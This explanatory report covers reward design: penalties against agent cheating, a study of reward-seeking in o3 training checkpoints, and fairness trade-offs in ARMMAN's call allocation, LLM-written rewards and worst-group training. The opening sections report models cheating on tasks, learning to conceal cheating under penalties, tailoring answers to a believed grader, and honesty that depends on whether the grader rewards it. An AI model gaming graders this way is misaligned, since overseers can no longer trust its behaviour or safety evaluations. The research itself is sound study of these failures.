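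The penalty needed to deter cheating is smaller when the agent is more likely to solve the task honestly. If that probability is *q*, the threshold becomes (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.8, an agent that honestly solves half its tasks needs a penalty above 1.5, compared with 4 for an agent that solves none. This is consistent with Phi's behavior, since it stopped cheating on easier problems even though cheating still carried no penalty.

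At the opposite extreme, some tasks have no honest solution. Khalifa and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark of such tasks, on which leading models of the time cheated at rates of up to 76%. Those models are now old, and the benchmark was designed to tempt them to cheat, so the figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

Large penalties are risky when the detector sometimes mistakes honest failures for cheating. If it flags 5% of them, a penalty of 4 lowers their average reward by 0.2, and an agent may get more reward by not attempting the task. The share of cheating that goes undetected can also rise during training, because penalising visible signs of cheating can teach a model to conceal it. A penalty based on the initial share may therefore be too small later.

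### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

If a model cheats less after a penalty, it may have become less inclined to cheat, or it may have learned what the grader punishes and still be willing to cheat where it expects no punishment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure the second tendency. They call it reward-seeking, meaning that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

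Telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test because the model may not believe it, so Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of Python loop and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy used it in 80% of its programs and the second in 35%, the gap would be 45 points. A model that ignored both sets of preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the leadership's preferences would have a negative gap.

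They applied this test to successive versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved during a training run aimed only at improving its abilities. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general.

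The same dependence appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether its documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task at any cost. The early version's depended on this much less.

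To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly. Because the unmodified model also had a gap, a positive gap alone is not evidence of cheating. The o3 versions also came from before any safety training, so the results don't show how a released model would behave.

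If a model is strongly reward-seeking, a penalty may teach it only that a particular grader penalises a particular behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could also score well on safety tests because it recognises what they reward. They cite related evidence from Anthropic, whose monitoring of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness, but it needs some idea of what the grader rewards before it can behave differently when no grader is present.

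## What happens to other groups when a reward is changed to favour a neglected one?

Some organisations use a reward function to decide who receives a scarce service. Changing the function to give one group more of the service means giving others less. The best-documented case is ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated phone messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90% of these women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months.

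Health workers also call some of the women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening. The workers can reach only 2–4% of the women in a week, according to *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023). In April 2022 ARMMAN began using a program called SAHELI to choose whom to call, and the program has since served more than 350,000 mothers.

### How the program ranks people

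SAHELI treats the choice as a restless bandit problem. Each mother is an arm, as on a slot machine, and calling her is a pull. The arms are "restless" because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each week a mother is engaged and 0 otherwise, whoever she is.

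Finding the best schedule of calls for thousands of people would take far too much computing, so the program uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. A mother's Whittle index is the smallest subsidy the planner would have to receive, for each week she gets no call, to make calling her and not calling her equally good. Each week the program looks up every mother's index and lists the mothers with the highest indexes for a call.

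For example, a mother who has stopped listening might have a 20% chance of listening next week without a call and a 60% chance with one. Once she is listening, she has an 80% chance of continuing either way. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting her to listen next week is worth

$$D = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9\,(0.8 - 0.2)} \approx 2.17$$

engaged weeks, because a mother who listens in one week is more likely to listen in later ones. The call raises her chance by 0.4 and takes effect a week later, so her index is 0.9 × 0.4 × 2.17, or about 0.78. A second mother has a 70% chance of coming back on her own and an 80% chance with a call, but is otherwise the same. Her index is only about 0.10.

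The index therefore measures how much difference a call makes, which may have little to do with how much help a mother needs. A very poor mother could rank low because she shares a phone and rarely gets to answer it. The designer can move a neglected group up the ranking by raising its reward. If an engaged week in that group earns 2 instead of 1, every index in the group doubles.

### Two calls for four people

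Suppose only two calls are available for four people. A has a low income and little education, and would gain 0.2 from a call. B has a low income and a good education, and would gain 0.3. C has a high income and a good education, and would gain 0.5. D has a high income and little education, and would gain 0.4. The table shows each person's priority score, which is their gain multiplied by their group's reward.

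| Reward for low income | A | B | C | D | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for high income | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.5** | **0.4** | 0.9 |
| Doubled | 0.4 | **0.6** | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tripled | **0.6** | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

By default, C and D get the calls, and nobody with a low income does. The reward function has no term for income, so low-income people are left out only because C and D respond better to a call. Doubling the reward for low-income people gives B a call but drops D, so nobody with little education gets one. Tripling it also gives A a call, and the total gain falls to 0.5.

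The allocation of calls changes abruptly as the multiplier rises, like the delivery robot's switch from fast to cautious. B and C receive the calls at any multiplier between 1.33 and 2.5. Above 2.5, the low-income group gains another 0.2 and C loses 0.5.

The lower total is not necessarily a mistake, because the total counts a week of listening as equally valuable for everybody, and the advice may matter more to a woman who can't afford a doctor. But someone has to judge whether it does, and whoever multiplies the reward by three makes that judgement without stating it.

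### When a language model writes the reward

Health workers know which groups need attention, but few of them write reward functions. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them from plain-language requests. Google's Gemini Pro receives a request and a list of what ARMMAN records about each mother, then writes several candidate reward functions in code. A program simulates the calls that would result from each candidate. Gemini then receives a breakdown of the engaged weeks by age, income and education group, picks the candidate that best fits the request, and starts another round from it.

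They tested this on 16 requests in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. They also wrote a reference reward function by hand for each request. On their scale, 0 is the result of calling people at random and 1 is that of training on the reference. The language model's rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for ARMMAN's default reward, and beat the default on all 16 requests. Without the step that gives Gemini simulated results, the language model's average was 0.87.

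These scores show that the method did what people asked, but they don't measure its effect on everyone else. For a request to favour older mothers, the reference reward gives 2.1 for an engaged week in the oldest group and 0.1 in any other, so a policy could score close to 1 while almost ignoring everyone under 50. The information given to Gemini has a similar weakness. It consists of each group's share of all engaged weeks, which can rise because the group's members are doing better or because others are doing worse. In the four-person example, the low-income share of the gain from calls rises from zero to 38% to 100%, so someone looking only at shares would choose to triple the reward.

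*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) examined how prioritising one group affects others. It simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week, and wrote the rewards with a slightly modified version of Behari and colleagues' method. After a request to prioritise low-income mothers, engagement rose among them but fell among highly educated mothers, whom the request had not mentioned. The paper shows this fall in a chart but gives no figure for it. It attributes such shifts to correlations between features. If poorer mothers tend to have less schooling, for example, moving calls towards them also moves calls away from the highly educated. A health worker who checked only the results by income would miss the fall among highly educated mothers.

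Requests to favour two groups sometimes had bad results for one of them. In one case, Gemini was asked to favour older mothers and low-income mothers, and chose a reward that strongly helped one group and harmed the other. It also often chose rewards that were not Pareto-optimal.

A mistake in the reward code can favour the wrong people. In an example in the appendix to *Balancing Act*, the request is to favour young mothers, but the code rewards only feature 7, which the accompanying list gives as schooling up to between the sixth and ninth grades. The number may come from an older list, since the prompt mentions 43 features and lists only 19, but this kind of error is easy to miss.

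Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trained smaller models to write these rewards and asked for one that favoured both young and elderly mothers. Both rewards they print also include a bonus for low education, and one adds a bonus for low income. They suggest that a model may interpret "young" indirectly, through education or income, and that noisy training data encourages unusual interpretations. As printed, though, none of these bonuses depends on whether the mother listens. A bonus that a mother receives with or without a call cannot change her Whittle index, so the ranking would be the same as under the default reward. The printed formulas may be missing a multiplication.

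### Scoring every goal before choosing

*Balancing Act* addresses this by taking the final choice away from the language model. Gemini still writes 20 candidates for each request, but a separate program simulates each one and scores it on every goal. The user decides how to combine the scores. Choosing by sum favours the largest overall improvement, even if one group gets nearly all of it. Choosing by minimum favours the candidate whose worst score is highest. Choosing by product falls between the two, because a score near zero pulls the whole product down.

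The four people can illustrate the three rules. Suppose there are five candidate rewards, and the goals are to help people with low incomes and people with little education. Person A belongs to both groups, so A counts towards both goals.

| Reward | Who gets a call | Low-income gain | Low-education gain | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | C and D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
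| Low income doubled | B and C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income tripled | A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Low education tripled | A and D | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.8** | **0.12** | 0.2 |
| 1 extra for low income, 0.5 extra for low education | B and D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.12** | **0.3** |

Selecting by the sum gives A and D, selecting by the minimum gives B and D, and the product does not distinguish between them. All three rules reject the doubled low-income reward, which a health worker looking only at income might have accepted.

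The minimum rule gives A nothing, although A is the only person who is both poor and poorly educated. Each group's total still looks acceptable because B counts towards the total for the poor and D towards the total for the less educated. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering". The designer could add a separate goal for people who belong to both groups, but the number of such combinations grows quickly. ARMMAN's data has five age bands, seven income bands and seven levels of education, which make 245 combinations. In a simulation of 2,100 mothers, each combination would contain fewer than nine on average.

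In tests with two favoured groups, explicit selection did much better than the language model's own choice. Each figure below is either the sum or the smaller of the percentage changes in the two groups' engagement, relative to the default reward.

| Who or what chooses the reward | Sum of the two changes | Smaller of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | +6.2 | −5.3 |
| Selection by sum | +21.5 | +2.2 |
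| Selection by product | +20.6 | +2.1 |
| Selection by minimum | +11.5 | +2.1 |

Selection by minimum is meant to protect the group that gains less, but it did nothing for that group and halved the combined gain. The way the groups were defined may partly explain this. These figures cover only the most extreme band, such as the lowest of the seven income bands. When the researchers counted the lowest or highest three bands instead, selection by minimum did better than selection by sum on both measures. But every method then had a negative combined change, from −0.4 for selection by minimum to −8.7 for the language model. A reward aimed at the very poorest had probably moved calls away from mothers who were only slightly less poor.

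### Asking for no side effects

The same selection method can also limit side effects. For each feature that the request doesn't mention, the user can add a goal of keeping the distribution of engagement across that feature close to the default. The researchers measure the change with the earth mover's distance, which treats each group's engaged weeks as a pile of earth and multiplies the amount that has to be moved by how far it has to go. They tested the method on 18 requests, six naming one group and 12 naming two.

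| Method | Gain for the favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, asked only to favour the groups | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model, also asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Explicit selection, scoring only the favoured groups | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Explicit selection, also scoring side effects | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit to the favoured groups and barely reduced the shift. Explicit selection cut the shift by more than two thirds, from 0.316 to 0.099, and the favoured groups gained slightly more than before.

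That last result is odd because, with perfect scores, a program that optimises only for the favoured groups should do at least as well for them as one that also optimises for other goals. The difference of about two points may be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.9. It may also be due to errors in the scores. For instance, the program scores how well a candidate serves low-income mothers by using another reward function that Gemini wrote for that single goal, and this function may not match the group that the researchers measure afterwards.

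Moderate errors of this sort provably do limited damage. If every score is between 0.9 times and 1/0.9 times its true value, the chosen reward achieves at least 81% of what the best candidate would have achieved under the same rule. The method can lose one factor of 0.9 by underrating the best candidate and another by overrating the one it picks. The guarantee covers only the goals on the list, so it doesn't protect a group that was left out.

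Favouring particular groups also lowered total engagement, by 6.2% when the language model chose and 5.4% under explicit selection. Adding total engagement as a goal reduced the loss to 3.9%. These percentages understate how much of the calls' benefit was lost, because the total includes weeks in which mothers would have listened anyway. If the calls accounted for a fifth of engaged weeks, for example, a 5.4% drop in the total would mean losing 27% of the engagement they produce.

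### Why the trade-off may look different in practice

ARMMAN makes too few calls for researchers to estimate reliably how each kind of mother responds to one. The simulations in *Balancing Act* therefore use real data on how mothers behave without a call, but invented numbers for the effect of a call, based on the mother's age, income and education. In all three versions of the data, more education makes a call more effective and a higher income makes it less effective. In one version, education has ten times the influence of age.

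Highly educated mothers were therefore likely to get many calls under the default reward and had more to lose when calls moved elsewhere. Their loss was partly a result of the researchers' assumptions. If less educated mothers respond better in reality, the same request might do little harm to highly educated mothers. The simulated health workers could also call 10% of the mothers each week, several times ARMMAN's usual capacity.

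Even if the numbers were right, people could disagree about whether this was a failure. When the number of calls is fixed, giving more calls to low-income mothers means giving fewer to others, and many health workers would be content for postgraduates to get fewer. The measure of unintended shift counts every departure from the default as equally bad, including a shift towards mothers who can't read. That makes sense only if the default distribution was fair, and the default simply favours whoever responds most to a call. A user who wants to protect only some groups would have to choose goals that protect those groups.

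The harm to the losing group is also limited, because every mother still receives the automated messages and can request a call by ringing a free number and hanging up.

### What the field trials measured

ARMMAN and its research partners have tested the ranking itself on real mothers. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the first trial, which began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. The trial had 23,003 women in three groups: one got no calls, one got calls in order of enrolment, and one got calls by Whittle index. Health workers made about 225 calls a week to each of the last two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to.

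The decline in engagement was 32% smaller with the index than with no calls. Calling women in order of enrolment, which might seem the fairest method, reduced the decline by only 5%, a difference that could easily be chance. It gave the disadvantaged little protection because the calls mostly went to women whose behaviour they didn't change. The direct comparison between the two calling methods was less conclusive (p = 0.098).

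In a later trial with 9,000 women, the researchers compared two ways of predicting how mothers respond. The older method trains the model to predict as accurately as possible, while the newer one, decision-focused learning, trains it to produce the schedule with the most total engagement. Over six weeks, the newer method reduced the decline by 31% and the older one by 10%. The older method had also produced the 32% reduction in the first trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

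A third study checked whether the calls changed behaviour as well as listening. Three months after their due dates, 31% of the women who had received calls were still taking calcium tablets, compared with 24% of similar women who hadn't. Women who had received calls were also more likely to answer correctly about their baby's birth weight. *Decisions and Deployment* lists a rise in iron tablets, from 23% to 28%, as significant too, but the p-value is 0.098. The interviews covered various health topics and the account gives results for only these three questions, which is a reason for some caution.

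All these trials used the default reward, and the published account doesn't break the results down by income or education. The trials support using restless bandits to raise average engagement, but they don't show which mothers benefited. Behari and colleagues' rewards and the selection method have been tested only in simulation. A field trial could compare the default with a reweighted reward and report engagement separately for each group, including groups that the new reward leaves out.

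### A bonus that shrinks as the group catches up

A fixed weight keeps favouring a group even after it has caught up. In *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, Sharma and Meshram (2026) propose adding a term to the Whittle index. The term grows while a group is behind a target and shrinks when it is ahead. They simulate electric cars in a car park with too few chargers. Class A cars make up 70% of arrivals and need 2 to 6 periods of charging. Class B cars need 6 to 13 periods and have less time to spare before they leave, so many of them can go uncharged under the ordinary index.

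The program keeps a running deficit, λ, for class B:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\eta \times \text{arrivals} - \text{completions})\}$$

Here η is the target share of cars that finish charging, and α controls how fast the deficit changes. With a target of one half, if ten cars arrive and three finish, the deficit grows by 2α. The program adds the deficit to the index of every class B car that can still finish in time. Sharma and Meshram set α at only 0.00005, but with their settings the ordinary index is 0.8 for every car that has time to spare, so even a tiny addition decides which of them goes first.

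Reserving 30% of the chargers for class B matches its share of arrivals. But the average class B car needs more than twice as much charging as the average car in the other class, so class B would need about half of all the charging time to have the same chance of finishing. The running deficit gave class B a higher completion rate than the reservation did at every capacity tested.

It also lowered the operator's profit. In a second set-up with 80 parking spaces, the loss was largest with 20 to 25 chargers and disappeared with 50, when there was enough capacity for both classes.

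For ARMMAN, the equivalent would be a target engagement rate for a neglected group. The target would have to be achievable. If calls could not raise engagement that far, the deficit would keep growing until the group's members outranked all the other mothers, who would then get only the leftover calls.

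## Does training for the worst-off group solve the problem?

The running deficit in Sharma and Meshram's car park raises a group's priority while it is behind its target. Worst-group training applies a similar idea as a model learns. A program measures how badly the model does for each group, gives more weight to the groups doing worst, adjusts the model and measures again. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, rather than from reinforcement learning. A classifier is trained to lower a loss, a number that rises as its answers get worse, rather than to raise a reward.

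### How the weights move

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has about 1% of the influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *L*_g for the average loss in group *g*. Their method gives each group a weight, *q*_g, and repeats two steps:

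$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The first step multiplies each weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so they add to 1. The second step changes the parameters to reduce the weighted loss. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of examples. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 1.2 and 0.4, and η is 0.5. After one update, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses stay the same, the next two updates raise the first group's weight to 0.69 and then 0.77. The weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

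Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks. In CelebA, the model has to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, so a model can do well on average by associating blond hair with women. In Waterbirds, the model has to distinguish water birds from land birds, and 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background, water or land. In MultiNLI, it has to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

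| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Fixed extra weight for small groups | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | **88.9%** |
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | **91.4%** |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | **77.7%** |

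On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose by 41 points and average accuracy fell by 2, but even a small fall in the average can mean many new errors. If the test photographs contain the same share of blond men, the model classified roughly 35 more blond men correctly in every 10,000 photographs, and 235 more of everybody else incorrectly.

The fixed weights make every group count equally, whatever its size. They worked fairly well on the two image tasks, but on MultiNLI the worst group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think the weights overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. A group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, and the adaptive weights respond to the difficulty itself. Better fixed weights may not exist, because neural networks can have a solution that protects the worst group but that no fixed weighting would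 select, much as no weighted sum selected the delivery robot's moderate policy.

With standard settings, worst-group training did not improve the worst group's accuracy on new CelebA photographs, which was 41.1% with or without the method. The model had memorised the training photographs, so its loss was close to zero in every group and the method had no high-loss group to prioritise. The method improved worst-group accuracy only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, by stopping training early or penalising large parameters.

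Researchers also tried increasing the training loss of small groups, because models tend to do worse on new examples from groups with little data. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they made the adjustment too large, small groups did better at the expense of large ones.

### Who would accept the exchange?

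The loss in average accuracy was small in those experiments, but nothing in the objective keeps it small. Suppose a model makes errors for 20% of people in group X, which is 10% of the population, and for 5% of people in group Y, which is the other 90%. Retraining for the worst-off group has the following effect.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Change per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 20% | 15% | 5 fewer errors |
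| Group Y | 5% | 14% | 81 more errors |
| Everyone | 6.5% | 14.1% | 76 more errors |

Someone who follows the maximin rule, which judges a system by its worst-off group, would accept this change because the worst error rate falls from 20% to 15%. A utilitarian who counts every error equally would reject it because the total number of errors more than doubles. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else would accept it only if they counted an error in group X as more than 16 times as bad as one in group Y. Strict egalitarians would welcome the gap shrinking from 15 points to 1, although nearly two thirds of that reduction comes from group Y's error rate rising.

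There is also a practical argument for the retrained model, since the mix of people may change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses worst-group training for medical data, grouping patients by the combination of tests they have had, and doctors may order different tests in future. In the example, the retrained model would have the lower average error if X grew from 10% to more than 64% of people. That is a large change, and with a smaller one the retrained model would still have the higher average error.

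Maximin can also be wasteful. It gives the same score to a model with error rates of 15% and 14% on two groups as to one with 15% and 6%, because the second group isn't the worst in either case. A designer can avoid this by breaking ties between models based on their error rates for the next-worst group.

### When groups of users want different answers

For a chatbot, the groups may be users with different tastes. A reward model trained on everybody's choices will mostly learn what the majority likes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on two simulated groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, it predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for that group and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

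Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a chatbot trained on a single reward must fall short for a given group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − *s*), where *s* is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If ε stays the same, shrinking a group from half the population to almost nothing only doubles this minimum, so a group's unusual preferences can matter more than its small size.

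Their method learns a separate reward model for each group without data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. In their tests, it sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. Reinforcement learning then updates the chatbot to increase the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answers over those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B.

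| Pair of groups | Group | One reward, 10:1 users | One reward, equal users | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| | Minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | **60.0%** |
| P2 | Majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| | Minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | **56.0%** |
| P3 | Majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| | Minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | **55.6%** |

With MaxMin, the minority gained 10 to 15 points over the chatbot trained on lopsided data, and the majority gained slightly too. But MaxMin's own training data appears to have contained equal numbers from each group, so the middle column is probably the fairer comparison, and there the minority gained 2 to 8 points. In a few other comparisons, with ratios of 2:1 or 6:1, the majority lost up to about one point under MaxMin. All these figures come from 50 prompts, with GPT-4 acting as both the users and the judge.

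*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when one group supplies much less data than another, which is when a minority most needs the help. The paper's method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, so it needs the small group's data only to learn how that group differs.

MaxMin also has to compare rewards between groups, which is difficult because in the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst off. A designer needs to put the rewards on a common scale first, and the choice of scale is partly a judgement about whose dissatisfaction counts for more. *MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin is closely related to an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, except that MaxMin's weights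 are chosen to suit the worst case instead of set by hand. It argues that both approaches have practical limitations.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid using a reward model in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They compute a separate loss for each group and adjust the group weights as Sagawa and colleagues do, with a further correction for group size. The prompt also states which group the user belongs to, so the model can give different groups different answers. They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation.

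Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Over five runs, the method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups, though they show these results only in charts, without exact numbers. The method moved weight to groups 2 and 5. If the groups follow the order in which the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. In that case, giving extra weight to small groups instead would have mainly favored China, which was already doing comparatively well.

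However, a group can have high loss because its members disagree with each other, even when training hasn't neglected them. If members of one group split 60–40 on every question and members of another split 90–10, a perfect model would still have an average log loss of 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Worst-group training would keep shifting weight to the first group, although no model could achieve a lower loss on it.

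Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They suggest blending the two aims:

$$(1-\chi)\times\text{average loss} + \chi\times\text{worst group's loss}$$

With errors in place of losses, this formula would select the retrained model for groups X and Y only if χ were above about 0.60. The designer again sets a weight by hand, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose it. They also report no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

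*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's method of scoring each attempt relative to others has a related structural flaw when users' rewards follow different distributions. It proposes a modified normalisation to treat users' preferences more equally.

### Groups that nobody listed

Like selection by minimum in the ARMMAN simulations, worst-group training protects only the groups on its list and can miss people in a particular combination of groups. Suppose a clinic's booking program offers appointments to young people in the city and old people in the countryside, but not to old people in the city or young people in the countryside. If the four combinations are equally common, half of the people in each group (young, old, city and countryside) get appointments. Worst-group training that lists only those four groups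 would leave their weights unchanged, even though two of the four combinations get no appointments.

Kearns and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). They considered all the subgroups that a chosen family of rules can describe, which can be far too many to check one by one. They proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts people's labels slightly better than chance, which is a standard learning problem. The two problems are related because if a subgroup gets appointments unusually often, belonging to it helps predict who gets one. The learning problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often handle it well enough.

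Their remedy resembles worst-group training, except that the list of groups grows. An auditor program searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, a learner program adjusts the classifier, and the two steps repeat. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied the requirements for each listed group while substantially violating them for intersections of those groups. The auditor can still find only subgroups that the recorded data describe, so it can't detect that disabled patients are missing out if the clinic doesn't record disability.

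An imperfect list of groups can still help a lot. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant features, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy for the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct list and 37.8% with ordinary training. Lipstick worked because it closely tracks gender in celebrity photographs. A neglected group with no such stand-in would gain much less.

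### Equality by making people worse off

If the designer had raised group Y's errors from 5% to 20% and left group X's at 20%, the gap would be zero and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that many current fairness measures lead to it, by making either the better-off groups or every group worse off.

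"The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning" attributes levelling down to how the field measures fairness. If a designer measures only how performance is distributed between groups, making the better-off group worse off counts as much as improving results for the worse-off group. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" because few designers have deliberately chosen it. It also finds that the field doesn't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down, and proposes looking at the harms people suffer instead.

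Maximin is less open to this criticism than a rule that only minimises the gap, because harming Y does not improve the maximin score unless X gains. So the retraining of X and Y is not pure levelling down. Whether it is justified depends on how the errors affect people. Five fewer missed cancers could justify 81 more unnecessary follow-up appointments, but if every error is a missed cancer, accepting 81 more to prevent five is very hard to defend.

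### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

Each group in the bird and blond-hair tasks combines a correct answer with a misleading clue, so worst-group training is also a way to stop a model from using a shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens to image classifiers when there are two shortcuts. Its UrbanCars task is to tell city cars, such as saloons, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the type of vehicle 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the vehicle, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

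Suppose a designer knows about the backgrounds but not the objects, and groups the images by background for worst-group training. Images of vehicles against the wrong background get the most weight. In 95% of those images, the object still matches the vehicle, so the model can reduce its loss by relying more on hydrants and cows. Li and colleagues found that many existing methods, including some designed to remove shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another.

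The worst group's accuracy can hide the change. In UrbanCars, the hardest images have both clues wrong, and these make up only 0.25% of the training set. In an invented example, a correction for backgrounds might have these effects:

| Images with | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background wrong | 65% | 90% |
| Only the object wrong | 85% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 40% | 50% |

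The worst group has improved by 10 points even though the model now relies more on the object. Li and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy drops for each clue separately and for both together.

Their own remedy, which uses edited images to counter several known types of shortcut together, reportedly avoids the problem. It needs a list of the shortcuts, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why some information of this kind is necessary. Two causal accounts can fit the same training data equally well but imply that different clues will remain reliable. The paper also notes that real corrections cover only some shortcuts, and that the field has lacked a theory of when fixing one strengthens another. Fixing one shortcut doesn't always strengthen others. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a mixture of strong and weak shortcuts may make a model rely less on the strong ones, but says the interactions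 need more study.

All of these shortcut results come from classifiers. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from one small chatbot model, which gave shorter but more confident answers when Lamparth and colleagues trained it with a length penalty.

### When every group can gain

Better methods can sometimes improve accuracy both on average and for the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, switching from ordinary to worst-group training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6% and average accuracy from 95.7% to 96.6%. But that penalty had badly hurt ordinary training, which had the better average when Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a classifier for the Adult data set, a standard test based on census records,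 that had the best average accuracy (71.5%) and worst-group accuracy (61.3%) of the methods compared.

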